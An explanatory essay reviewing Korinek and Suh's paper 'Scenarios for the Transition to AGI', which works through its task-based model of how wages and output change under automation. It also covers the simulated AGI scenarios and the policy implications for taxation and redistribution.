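# Korinek and Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI": wages and output under automation

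## The question the paper asks and the assumptions it makes

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how output and wages change as machines learn to do more and more of the work that people do. The process ends in artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can perform. Korinek and Suh ask whether AGI would raise wages or make them collapse.

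Wages can keep rising as long as some work remains that only people can do and capital (the machines, factories, robots and computers used in production) grows fast enough to keep pace with automation. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital doing the same work. Wages can fall to that level earlier, while some tasks still require people, if automation outpaces the growth of capital.

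The paper's definition of AGI is demanding because it includes physical work. A few months earlier, Korinek (2023) had used a looser definition that covers only intellectual tasks, in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. A system that could do all desk work but not mend a pipe would be AGI under the looser definition. In the model, people would still have tasks that only they could do, so the result for full automation would not yet apply.

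### The authors and the paper's history

Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, according to a university profile by Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Suh earned a doctorate at the same university in 2024, and Korinek was one of three advisers on Suh's dissertation, *Labor Market Implications of Technological Change*.

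The 2023 magazine article already had charts of output and wages from the model, and cited a UVA working paper. The full paper followed in March 2024 on the preprint server arXiv and in the working-paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR). It has stayed a working paper. Korinek's university page, UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek*, lists it as one, with the original date of March 2024. RePEc, the main index of economics papers, lists the same three versions and no journal version in its author record *Donghyun Suh*.

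In 2025, after the paper appeared, Korinek joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (UVA Darden, 2025). Anthropic later hired him, on leave from the university, to lead its work on how transformative AI could reshape the economy. The 2024 paper predates both ties, but his later work does not. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor model and was published through the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, with a note that the views are the authors' own. A reader may want to discount that work a little, though it is hard to say in which direction, because a company that sells AI gains when people believe AI is powerful and probably loses when they believe it will make them poor.

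### What the model inherits

Textbook growth models treat labour and capital as the two inputs to production. In a task model, firms produce output by completing many tasks, each done by either a worker or a machine. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the idea to a 1961 paper by David Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built it into a theory of growth in which inventions save labour but require more capital, and firms adopt a machine only where wages are high enough to make it worth buying. Workers who lose one task move to the others, where each now has more capital to work with, so wages can rise as machines spread.

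Twenty years later, Nakamura and Zeira found two faults in the 1998 model. It allowed no productivity growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain, and it drove the labour share (the fraction of total income paid as wages) to zero in the long run. Neither result fits the historical record. To fix this, they added a steady supply of new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, did something similar and added a mechanism that slows automation. Automation makes labour cheaper, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new work for people. Under some conditions the economy then settles into balanced growth, with automation and new tasks advancing together.

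The earlier literature mostly kept labour's place secure. Nakamura and Zeira assume that the labour share does not go to zero, and they acknowledge that this is "actually an assumption on the future". Korinek and Suh drop that assumption. They still model production as a set of tasks, but they leave out the supply of new tasks and study what happens near and at full automation. Their subject is more or less what Zeira came to regard as a fault in the old model.

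### The production function

Line up all tasks by complexity, meaning how hard each is for a machine, and call a task's place in the line i. Machines can do every task up to some point I, the automation index. Below that point a firm can use capital k(i), labour ℓ(i), or both, and above it only labour will do. The amount y(i) of task i that gets done is therefore

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) for i < I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) for i ≥ I.

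Output Y combines all the tasks:

Y = A · [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here A is the general level of productivity. Φ(i) is the fraction of tasks no harder than i, so Φ(I), or Φ for short, is the share of tasks that are automated. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Every task enters the formula in the same way, so firms spread capital K evenly over the automated tasks and labour L evenly over the rest. That collapses the integral into two terms:

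Y = A · [ Φ^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This version holds in the paper's Region 1, where labour is scarce, workers do only unautomated tasks, and each worker earns more than a unit of capital. In Region 2, labour is no longer scarce, some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

With σ = 0.5, the value in the paper's simulations, the formula becomes Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]. If machines can do half of all tasks and there are ten units of capital for each worker, doubling the capital raises output by about 5 per cent, while doubling the number of workers raises it by about 83 per cent. Output is limited mainly by labour, so in a competitive market workers receive most of the income.

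### The assumptions, and the doubts they invite

Korinek and Suh's most consequential assumption is that all work consists of a fixed set of atomistic tasks, units far smaller than the tasks in a job description. New jobs still appear, but each is a new combination of old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of wording instructions for an AI system. New jobs therefore cannot offset automation the way new tasks can in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, because a machine that can do the old tasks can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. The assumption is easy to believe if the tasks are small enough, but nobody has a list of them, so nobody can measure what share machines can do or check that the list never grows. Korinek has since loosened the assumption by letting users of the 2026 model set how many new labour tasks are created for each automated one.

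Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. This puts all human work on a single scale, and people have tracked the growth of computing power for decades. In his magazine article, Korinek argues that even emotion, creativity and intuition are outputs of a brain that processes information. Even if he is right, computation may not be what holds machines back in every job. A robot plumber also needs hands, and it needs training data that may not exist. The 2026 model partly reflects this limit, since it covers AI's effects only on cognitive occupations and stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics.

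The automation index then grows exponentially, I = I₀ · e^(gt), at a fixed rate g that is set outside the model. The paper cites Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a precedent. Korinek also points out that the computation used to train the leading AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade. These trends are a fair reason to expect growth, but a weaker reason to expect growth that is unaffected by the rest of the economy. If wages fall in this model, automation continues at the same pace, whereas in the older models cheap labour would slow it down. This assumption is probably the first one to examine for anyone who finds the paper's darker results too pessimistic.

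The paper assumes that tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Plenty of typing does not make up for missing judgement, so the scarce task limits total output. The main results need only σ < 1, and the simulations use 0.5 as a standard value. Korinek and colleagues (2026) use the same value, which they trace to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. There is no obvious reason why a figure for three groups of occupations should also hold for atomistic tasks. Nakamura and Zeira had to assume an elasticity above 1, because otherwise firms in their model would not adopt newly invented tasks.

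Within an automated task, one worker equals one unit of capital, so the first formula simply adds them as k(i) + ℓ(i). This is partly a choice of units, since a unit of capital can be defined as whatever replaces one worker. But that definition sets the rate of exchange for only one task, and Korinek and Suh apply the same rate to every automated task permanently. Real machines tend to become much more productive than people at the tasks they can do, as spreadsheets did at adding up columns. In the model, a general rise in A improves machines and workers by the same proportion. Leaving out machines' growing advantage could matter for wages, because when tasks are complements, cheaper machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and colleagues list productivity growth in tasks that machines already do as a channel their own model still omits, and one that might help sustain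 the labour share.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" assumes perfect markets and full employment. Wages adjust until firms want to hire the whole labour force, and displaced workers move to other tasks immediately and at no cost. In the basic model, capital moves just as freely. These simplifications are normal for a paper about the long run, and they separate the effect of automation from the effects of bad institutions. But because nobody can be unemployed, all the harm to workers must appear as lower pay. Korinek himself warned in 2023 that organisational frictions, regulation and chip shortages, among other things, could slow AGI's spread through the economy. The assumption of full employment may also leave out a considerable part of the harm. When Korinek and colleagues let displaced workers spend time searching for jobs, nearly one in five cognitive workers was unemployed by 2030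 in their most extreme scenario.

Finally, a single representative household owns all the labour and all the capital. It chooses how much to consume and save over an infinite future, and its saving builds the capital stock. This assumption gives a clean account of how fast capital grows, which the paper needs because wages depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. But it makes the basic model nearly useless for questions of welfare, because the household would still be rich from owning every robot if it lost its wages, and the model includes no one who loses their wages and owns nothing. An extension gives workers different skills, so that machines overtake some before others, but it does not divide the population into people who own capital and people who do not.

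### Two shapes for the distribution of tasks

The distribution Φ specifies how many hard tasks there are, and Korinek and Suh work with two main shapes for it.

In the unbounded case, task complexity has no upper limit. Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and which economists often fit to large fortunes. The share of tasks that machines cannot yet do is 1 − Φ(I) = I^(−λ), where a smaller λ means a thicker tail, with more very hard tasks in it. As the index I grows at rate g, that share shrinks at rate λg. If it shrinks at 1 per cent a year, half of the remaining tasks are automated in about 69 years and half of the rest in the next 69, so some always remain.

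The NBER and CEPR versions of the abstract give conditions for wage growth that look different but are equivalent. In the NBER version, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. In the CEPR version, Korinek and Suh require "a sufficiently thick infinite tail" in the distribution of task complexity. The long-run result depends only on the product λg, which is small when the tail is thick (low λ) or the automation index grows slowly (low g).

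In the bounded case, the hardest task has complexity I_max, and the automated share is Φ(I) = 1 − (1 − log I / log I_max)^β. Korinek and Suh set β = 1. Because the index I grows exponentially, the share then rises linearly over time until it reaches 100 per cent. The index would reach any finite I_max on a definite date.

Korinek gives the reasons for each shape in his magazine article. The unbounded case fits experience since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over simpler tasks and people moved on to harder ones. The bounded case rests on biology, since the brain is a finite organ and there must be some limit to the complexity of the tasks it can do. Taken literally, the second argument seems stronger. An infinite tail would require people to be capable of tasks of any complexity, and two centuries of moving to harder tasks do not show that people can keep doing so forever. The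 tail is more believable if it represents work that society reserves for people regardless of what machines can do. Korinek's examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixture of the two shapes, in which machines take over a large block of tasks within a few years while people keep a tail of other tasks for legal or cultural reasons.

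## What the mathematics proves about wages

If capital stays fixed, output and wages depend only on the automated share Φ, the capital stock K, the labour force L and the parameters A and σ, not on the shape of the task distribution. Korinek and Suh begin with this case, which needs the fewest assumptions, and then let capital grow.

### When labour stops being scarce

In Region 1, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−Φ) workers. All tasks count equally in output, so an extra unit of input is worth more in whichever kind of task has less of it. The wage w, compared with the return R on a unit of capital, is

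w/R = [ (K/Φ) / (L/(1−Φ)) ]^(1/σ).

Workers earn more than capital as long as the fraction in brackets is above 1, which means as long as

Φ < K/(K+L).

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, affects the size of labour's premium but not the level of automation at which it disappears. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, the premium disappears when 82 per cent of tasks are automated.

Beyond the threshold, if workers did only the tasks that machines can't, each of those tasks would have more labour than each automated task has capital. Firms therefore move some workers back to tasks that machines can also do. Output becomes A(K+L), and a worker and a unit of capital both earn A. More automation then adds nothing to output unless capital grows, because there are no spare machines to do the newly automated tasks. With fixed capital, the wage returns to its starting level, since A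 is also the wage in an economy where machines can't do any tasks.

### Why the wage rises and then falls

The wage in Region 1 is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/L)^(1/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ).

Automation affects the wage in two opposing ways. It raises output Y because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour in some tasks (the productivity effect). It also shrinks 1−Φ, which crowds workers into fewer tasks and makes an extra worker less valuable in each (the displacement effect). The wage rises only if output grows by a larger percentage than 1−Φ shrinks, which happens when few tasks are automated. Near the threshold, the output gain from automating another task falls to zero while the crowding gets worse, so the wage must peak in between.

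Korinek and Suh's simulations start from σ = 0.5, A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608, which gives workers about 66 per cent of income. The figures below come from putting those starting values into the formulas above and raising Φ while capital stays at 4.6, and are not in their paper.

| Automated share | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
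| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 82.1% (threshold) | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

Between the first two rows, output rises by 19 per cent, but the tasks left to people shrink by 23 per cent, so the wage falls. At the threshold, output is 31 per cent higher than at the start, while the wage is about a third of its starting level.

With σ = 0.5 there is a simple formula for the peak. The fixed-capital wage is highest when the unautomated share equals

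1/√(1 + K/L),

which is 42 per cent here, or Φ = 58 per cent. The calibrated economy therefore starts just past its peak, at a wage about 1 per cent below the maximum of 1.42. From there on, wages can grow only if capital does.

That qualifies a claim in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023). They call the initial rise in wages robust, because a small increase in automation from today's level works like technology that makes labour more productive. They also show algebraically that automation spreads capital more thinly. At these starting values, this second effect is just large enough to lower wages if no capital is added.

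The fall can be much steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, total wages grow until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before automation reaches the threshold at 91 per cent. Abundant capital and strong complementarity make wages grow for longer but also make the later fall larger.

It is harder to know how far wages would actually fall. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of the production function can fit today's data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. So the drop from 1.40 to 0.50 depends heavily on the assumption that one worker equals one unit of capital in every automated task. The finding that the two returns end up equal is more reliable than the level predicted for them.

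### What new capital can do

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the dynamic problem as a race between automation and capital accumulation. How fast capital accumulates depends on the household's saving. Its consumption grows at the rate

(R − ρ − δ)/η,

where ρ = 0.04 is the rate at which it discounts the future, δ = 0.1 is the rate at which capital wears out, and η = 2 measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption. The household wants to add capital whenever the return is above 14 per cent. At the start the return is about 16 per cent, and automation raises it.

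Proposition 5 places the wage between two bounds. The lower bound is the fixed-capital path in the table. The upper bound is the wage if capital adjusted instantly whenever automation advanced, so that its return never rose above 14 per cent. The upper bound is 2.2 at 70 per cent automation and 5.0 at 82.1 per cent, where the fixed-capital wage is 0.5. But reaching 5.0 would require about 28 units of capital, six times the initial stock, and staying on the upper bound at 90 per cent automation would require about 89. This upper bound would rise without limit as long as some tasks could be done only by humans.

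At full automation both bounds equal A, so the wage does too. In his dissertation, Suh describes this as a collapse that happens "regardless of the rate of capital accumulation". This result is the strongest in the paper. The bounds hold for any distribution of tasks and any ordinary preferences about saving, provided the economy does not start with too much capital, and the wage at full automation follows from the production function alone. The result requires A to stay constant, as it does throughout the basic model.

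Korinek and Suh derive the savings rate that would hold the wage steady while automation is still incomplete. It is proportional to the speed of automation. At the starting values, if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the household must save about 0.8 per cent of output on top of replacing worn-out capital. At 10 per cent a year, it must save about 8 per cent. The required rate also rises as automation advances. At Φ = 70 per cent, with capital still at 4.6, it is more than twice as high for the same 1 per cent pace.

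### Three long-run outcomes

Proposition 7 covers the long run in the unbounded case, where the Pareto tail has no upper limit. The outcome depends on how λg, the rate at which the remaining tasks disappear, compares with (A − ρ − δ)/η, the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing. With the paper's parameters, that maximum is 18 per cent a year.

If λg is at or below 9 per cent, which is (1−σ) times the maximum of 18 per cent, capital accumulates fast enough that only the pace of automation limits growth. Wages then grow at λg/(1−σ), which is twice the automation rate. Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital accumulation limits growth, and wages grow at 1/σ times the difference between 18 per cent and λg. Above 18 per cent, automation proceeds faster than capital can accumulate, so the economy enters Region 2 and the wage falls to A.

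| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0 |
| 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 15% | 6% | 0 |
| above 18% | none; wage falls to A | 0 |

An automation rate of 18 per cent a year would remove half of the remaining human tasks in just under four years. Faster automation helps wages up to a rate of 9 per cent a year and hurts them beyond that. Even when wages grow quickly, workers' share of income can shrink towards zero because output grows faster.

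The table departs from the March 2024 text for automation rates between 9 and 18 per cent. In that text the labour share converges to one, which is almost certainly a misprint. At 12 per cent automation, wages grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18 per cent, so with a constant number of workers the labour share must fall towards zero. In the paper's appendix, capital's share tends to one for the same range. Korinek and Suh also consider a "second case" there, with a labour share of one, and reject it as contradictory. They may have accidentally copied that result into the proposition's own second case. The wording is the same in the copy on the website of GovAI, a research organisation that both authors list as an affiliation. The NBER's listing shows no revision, and no corrected version seems to exist.

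The proposition also replaces the household's choice with a fixed savings rate, equal to

(A − ρ − δ + ηδ)/(Aη),

or 56 per cent of output. That is more than twice what rich countries usually invest. It is the rate an optimising household would settle on if the return on capital rose to A, which happens only when automation is faster than 9 per cent a year. With slower automation it is too high. At 1 per cent automation, saving 56 per cent of output would push the return on capital down to about 9 per cent, well below the 14 per cent at which the household stops adding capital. If the household chose for itself, it would save about 40 per cent, and the labour share would settle near 40 per cent instead of 57. The 9 and 18 per cent thresholds and the wage growth rates would not change.

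Those thresholds depend heavily on A. Trammell and Korinek interpret the equivalent parameter in their survey as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, so A = 0.5 means a fully automated economy's machines could replace themselves in two years. If A were 0.3, the thresholds would be 4 and 8 per cent. Nobody has seen a fully automated economy, so there is little evidence for choosing A, and I would treat the 18 per cent as an illustration. The proposition also describes only where wages end up. An economy with a safe long-run rate of automation can still pass through Region 2 if machines take over many tasks before capital has had time to grow.

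### Minerals, automated research and scarce compute

Three extensions change the outcome of the race between automation and capital accumulation. One adds a factor that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals or land, which takes a constant share of income. Each new machine has less of this factor to work with, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and the household stops adding capital at some finite level K*. Automation eventually passes K*/(K*+L). By Proposition 10, the economy therefore enters Region 2 in finite time even if some tasks always remain for humans, as long as the automated share of tasks, Φ, approaches 100 per cent. The wage ends at ρ + δ, or 0.14 with the paper's parameters, well below the 0.5 of the basic model.

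In the simulation by Korinek and Suh, minerals account for 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and the economy enters Region 2 after 25. Those dates are hard to reconcile with the other parameters. If machines took over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, as in the paper's main simulation of gradual automation, they could do only about 69 per cent of tasks after 25 years. Labour would then have lost its scarcity only if capital had shrunk from 4.6 units to about 2.3. The simulation with minerals presumably uses faster automation or different starting values, which the paper does not list.

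Trammell and Korinek put the natural-resource share of income below 5 per cent and see no sign of it rising, so they doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit soon. But they also find that when machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is fixed, general technological progress keeps output growing while the wage stagnates at the return that savers demand on capital.

The second extension is much more favourable to workers. It lets AI do research, so that A is no longer constant. Since a worker in Region 2 earns A, rising productivity lifts even the collapsed wage. If Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Proposition 11 has output and wages heading to infinity in finite time once

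Γ / [(1−Φ)(1−θ)] > 1.

The parameter θ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas, and it is negative if ideas become much harder to find. With θ = 0, the condition is that Γ and Φ add up to more than 1. At the starting value of Φ, machines would need to do about 40 per cent of research tasks. Trammell and Korinek cite a less generous estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which corresponds to θ of about −2 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At that value, even fully automated research would not meet the condition until machines could do two-thirds of production tasks.

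The proof sets σ = 1, although the rest of the paper relies on σ < 1. This removes the ceiling that the remaining human tasks would otherwise put on output for any given A, however much capital there is. The proof also assumes a constant savings rate, no depreciation, and separate, fixed groups of researchers and production workers. Korinek and Suh also simulate a more general production function with optimal saving, and output explodes shortly after year 10, but this example doesn't prove the result in general. They expect fixed factors to slow both production and research eventually, and leave a model with both forces to later work.

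The wage result also assumes that A improves workers and machines equally. Trammell and Korinek give examples in which progress mainly improves robots, so firms shift capital away from the equipment that makes workers productive, and wages fall.

In the third extension, capital is specific to its task. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do a block of tasks, but each of them needs computing power that firms have not yet built. People go on doing the work at first. Proposition 13 divides what follows into three stages:

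- While computing power is scarce, each new unit competes directly with workers in the newly automatable tasks. Wages fall, and all investment goes into compute.
- Once there is enough to move every worker out of those tasks, more compute makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages rise, while the return on compute drops quickly.
- When compute earns no more than other capital, investment spreads across all types of capital and wages keep rising.

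Suppose the automatable share in the worked example jumps from 60.8 to 70 per cent and capital does not wear out. The formulas in the paper's proof then imply that the wage falls from 1.40 to about 1.15 as firms build the first 0.3 units of compute. It recovers to about 1.35 when compute reaches 0.7 units, but passes its old level only when total capital, including compute, reaches about 5.5 units, a fifth more than before the jump.

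## What the simulated scenarios show and what they imply for policy

The proofs establish where wages end up but not when they fall. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios to illustrate the timing. All four start from the same economy, in which machines can do 60.8 per cent of tasks, but differ in the distribution of task complexity.

| Scenario | Distribution of tasks | Pace of automation | Result |
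|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded (Pareto tail) | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise almost in step |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
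| Bout of automation | Mixture of bounded and unbounded | A large share within a few years, the rest slowly | Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In the 20-year scenario, machines take over about 2 percentage points of all tasks each year. As fewer tasks remain, this is a growing share of them, rising from 5 per cent a year at the start to 10 per cent by year 10 and 20 per cent by year 15. A little after year 14, the share passes 18 per cent, the rate above which capital accumulation is too slow to match automation in the long run. In the 5-year scenario, the share starts at 20 per cent, already above that threshold.

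Saving delays the collapse in wages much more in the slower scenario. If capital stayed at its starting level, labour would stop being scarce after about 11 years in the 20-year scenario and after 2.7 years in the 5-year one. In the simulations, new capital postpones the collapse until some time after year 14 in the 20-year scenario, but only until about year 3 in the 5-year one.

The bout of automation scenario most resembles a world in which AI quickly learns most desk work but little else. Wages collapse much as they do in the 5-year scenario, but capital keeps growing, and around year 9 there is enough of it to make labour scarce again. If the collapse comes at about year 3, workers spend some six years earning only what a unit of capital earns. A real bout could last much longer or be much milder. The size of the simulated bout depends on how the two distributions are weighted, and Korinek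 and Suh do not report the weighting they used.

### Where the numbers come from

The 5-year and 20-year timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, "but without much confidence". That would place it between 2028 and 2043. Hinton was talking about intelligence, whereas full automation in the model also requires machines that can do all physical work. In a footnote to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek expects robots that can do any human task to take longer than five years, so the aggressive scenario is probably too fast even by his own estimate.

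The 18 per cent growth rate is the fastest at which capital can grow in the long run. With the chosen parameters it equals (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, so it depends just as heavily on the value of A.

Wages fall as far as they do because the simulations assume that a worker does as much in automated tasks as one unit of capital. If a worker could do as much as three units, wages would settle at 1.50 instead of 0.50, slightly above where they started. If a unit of capital could do the work of two people, wages would settle at 0.25. The simulations can therefore show that wages peak and then fall to the level set by competition with machines, but not whether that level means poverty.

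In his International Monetary Fund article of December 2023, Korinek gave the business-as-usual scenario and each of the two AGI scenarios a probability above 10 per cent. Those minimums add up to only a little over 30 per cent, so they give little indication of which outcome is likely. He called the charts an "illustration of possibilities" and urged governments to stress-test their taxes and safety nets against every scenario. That seems the right use for the charts, because even a scenario with a 10 per cent probability can be worth a stress test. For that purpose, the exact year of the collapse matters less than whether the tax system would survive it.

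### Slowing automation to raise wages

If a government could slow automation and wanted only the fastest possible long-run wage growth, Proposition 12 implies that it should hold automation to a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. With the paper's parameters, that share is 9 per cent.

When Korinek and Suh apply this rule to the 20-year scenario, the government does nothing for about 14 years, because technology has not yet automated as many tasks as the rule would allow. After 14 years, automation at the rule's limit of 9 per cent a year would leave people with 28 per cent of the tasks that only they could do at the start, while the 20-year scenario leaves them with 30 per cent. Automation in the scenario overtakes the limit within the following year, and from then on the government holds it to the rule's slower path. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing.

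The slowed economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost 100 per cent of what it could have produced. Its growth also approaches 18 per cent, but so gradually that the economy falls further and further behind the fully automated one.

The rule is based only on long-run wage growth. A government that cared about the next ten years might want to act sooner, because at the starting values more automation lowers wages unless capital grows too. Also, with perfect markets and a single household, the unregulated outcome is already the best available, so slowing automation makes the household poorer even though it raises its wages. Slowing automation makes sense only if some people live on wages and others on capital.

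### Jobs reserved for people

A society could also decide to keep some tasks human for good, even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", a term from earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. Wages then depend on the share of tasks that society actually automates, rather than the share it could automate.

In the model, wages would rise greatly even if people kept only a small share of tasks. If they kept 5 per cent forever, labour would be scarce whenever there were more than 19 units of capital per worker. The household would keep saving until the return on capital fell to 14 per cent, and by then the wage would be about 35 times its starting level. (These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in it.) Wages rise this much because tasks are complements, so the reserved 5 per cent must be work the rest of the economy cannot do without.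 A law that only a human judge may send someone to prison might create such work, but a taste for human musicians might not if most listeners would settle for a machine when the human became expensive.

Korinek and Suh give two reasons why such reservations may not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving verdicts to people. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, a congregation might not know whether its priest was human.

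In the 2024 policy paper, Korinek lists eight sources of demand for human work after AGI. He expects four to be temporary: the time needed to build and install machines, unwritten know-how, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human. He considers the other four more fundamental: authentic human connection, the human identity of athletes and artists, religion, and keeping AI in line with human values. He thinks even these may shrink as machines improve and people get used to them. Korinek (2026) presented the same eight in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England.

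He predicts that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers will become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice to clients who prefer to hear it from a person. Their pay would depend almost entirely on that preference or on a licensing rule, and either could change quickly.

### Who loses when income moves to capital

The prediction that income will shift to capital owners is about their share of total income. The average person can get richer as this share grows, as the single household does in the AGI scenarios, so hardship depends on who owns the capital.

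If capital is fixed, a worker would need to own about 2.7 units of it, or 58 per cent of the average holding, to be as well off when labour stops being scarce as at the start. By then, a worker who owns the average 4.6 units is about 31 per cent better off, while one who owns nothing has lost almost two-thirds of their income. Most households in rich countries own less than 58 per cent of the average because wealth is so concentrated.

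Korinek and Suh model inequality more realistically in an extension where workers differ in skill, defined as the hardest task a person can do. Once the automation index passes a worker's skill level, that worker can do only tasks that machines can also do, and in effect becomes an extra unit of capital. Fewer workers are then left to do the tasks that machines cannot. If the index eventually passes the skill level of nearly all workers but never all of them, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers can earn ever-higher wages while the rest earn no more than the return on a unit of capital. In a variant where workers also differ in human capital, and so in how much they produce, those with the most human capital lose the most when the index reaches their skill level.

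Korinek and Suh put the wage of a worker whom machines have overtaken at A, or 0.50. This looks too high for the early stages of automation. By the model's own logic, such a worker should earn the same as a unit of capital, which approaches A only as automation nears completion. If machines had overtaken three in ten workers at the starting values, those three would earn only about 0.09 each, while the other seven would earn about 1.80 each. Workers overtaken early would then earn less, for a time, than everyone does after full automation.

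### Replacing wages as a source of income and tax

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* retells all four scenarios and draws eight policy challenges from them, starting with income distribution. Retirement pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health insurance depend on having had a job. Korinek argues that AGI would require ways to distribute income independently of work, such as a universal basic income. The problem is harder between countries, because poor countries that compete on cheap labour could lose that advantage, and no global institution can compensate them on a large scale.

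Korinek thinks compensation is affordable because it would take only "a small sliver" of the rapidly growing output, which is true later but perhaps not at the start. In the fixed-capital example, restoring every worker's original wage would take about 32 per cent of output when labour stops being scarce, and roughly 6 per cent after ten years of growth at 18 per cent a year. Compensation would be hardest to finance in the first years, when governments would also be losing revenue from taxes on wages.

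The policy paper therefore proposes that governments shift from taxing labour to taxing capital, including AI-related assets, or to new kinds of value-added tax. In October 2025, the journal of the Korea Institute of Public Finance published a report with a similar argument by Kim Junghoon, president of the Fiscal Policy Research Institute. According to Asia Business Daily's *In the AI Era, GDP Rises but Jobs Decline*, Kim used the business-as-usual scenario and the two AGI scenarios. Under business as usual, Korean growth could rise above 3 per cent despite a shrinking population, and worries about public finances would ease. In the 20-year scenario, jobs disappear, along with the base for income tax and social insurance, and the state comes to rely on companies' AI profits instead.

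That account is more drastic than the model, in which everyone stays employed and wages fall but do not disappear. The newspaper also describes business as usual as a world where new tasks keep emerging, whereas Korinek and Suh assume a fixed set of tasks. Neither difference changes the fiscal problem much, because a state that relies on wage taxes is in trouble whether wages disappear or fall by two-thirds.

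Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, show how much the tax base can matter in the United States even in a far milder scenario. They suppose that AI raises annual productivity growth by 1 percentage point for 30 years and displaces 6 per cent of workers. Federal debt ends up lower by 49 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise be if all the extra income goes to capital, and lower by 94 per cent of GDP if it goes to both capital and labour among the richest fifth of people. The results differ because they put the tax rate on the new capital income at about 15 per cent and the average rate on all of the richest fifth's income at about 26 per cent.

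The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank, disagrees with changing the tax base in advance and advises governments to spread AI through the economy and retrain workers instead. It built a simple model of how far labour's share would have to fall before tax revenue fell too. The model compares one year with the next, with the economy growing in between. This is a reasonable way to test whether next year's budget is safe, but it is less useful for assessing the risk of a collapse that might come after a decade of rising wages.

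The choice of tax matters as well as the timing. Before full automation, new capital keeps wages up, so a tax that discourages investment could hurt the workers it was meant to help. After full automation, the wage in the basic model equals A however much capital there is, so that objection no longer applies. The sequence of taxes that Korinek proposes with Lee Lockwood is consistent with this. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour consumption taxes at first and want governments to distinguish between AI that provides final services and AI that serves as productive investment. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they add a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems absorb so much of what the economy produces that taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue. Governments would then tax the systems themselves.

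### Slowing automation or sharing its gains

In the model, redistribution is materially better than slowing automation. A fully automated economy produces more than a slowed one, so a government could pay every worker the wage they would have earned under the slowdown and still have output left over. Any argument for slowing automation must therefore rest on factors outside the model.

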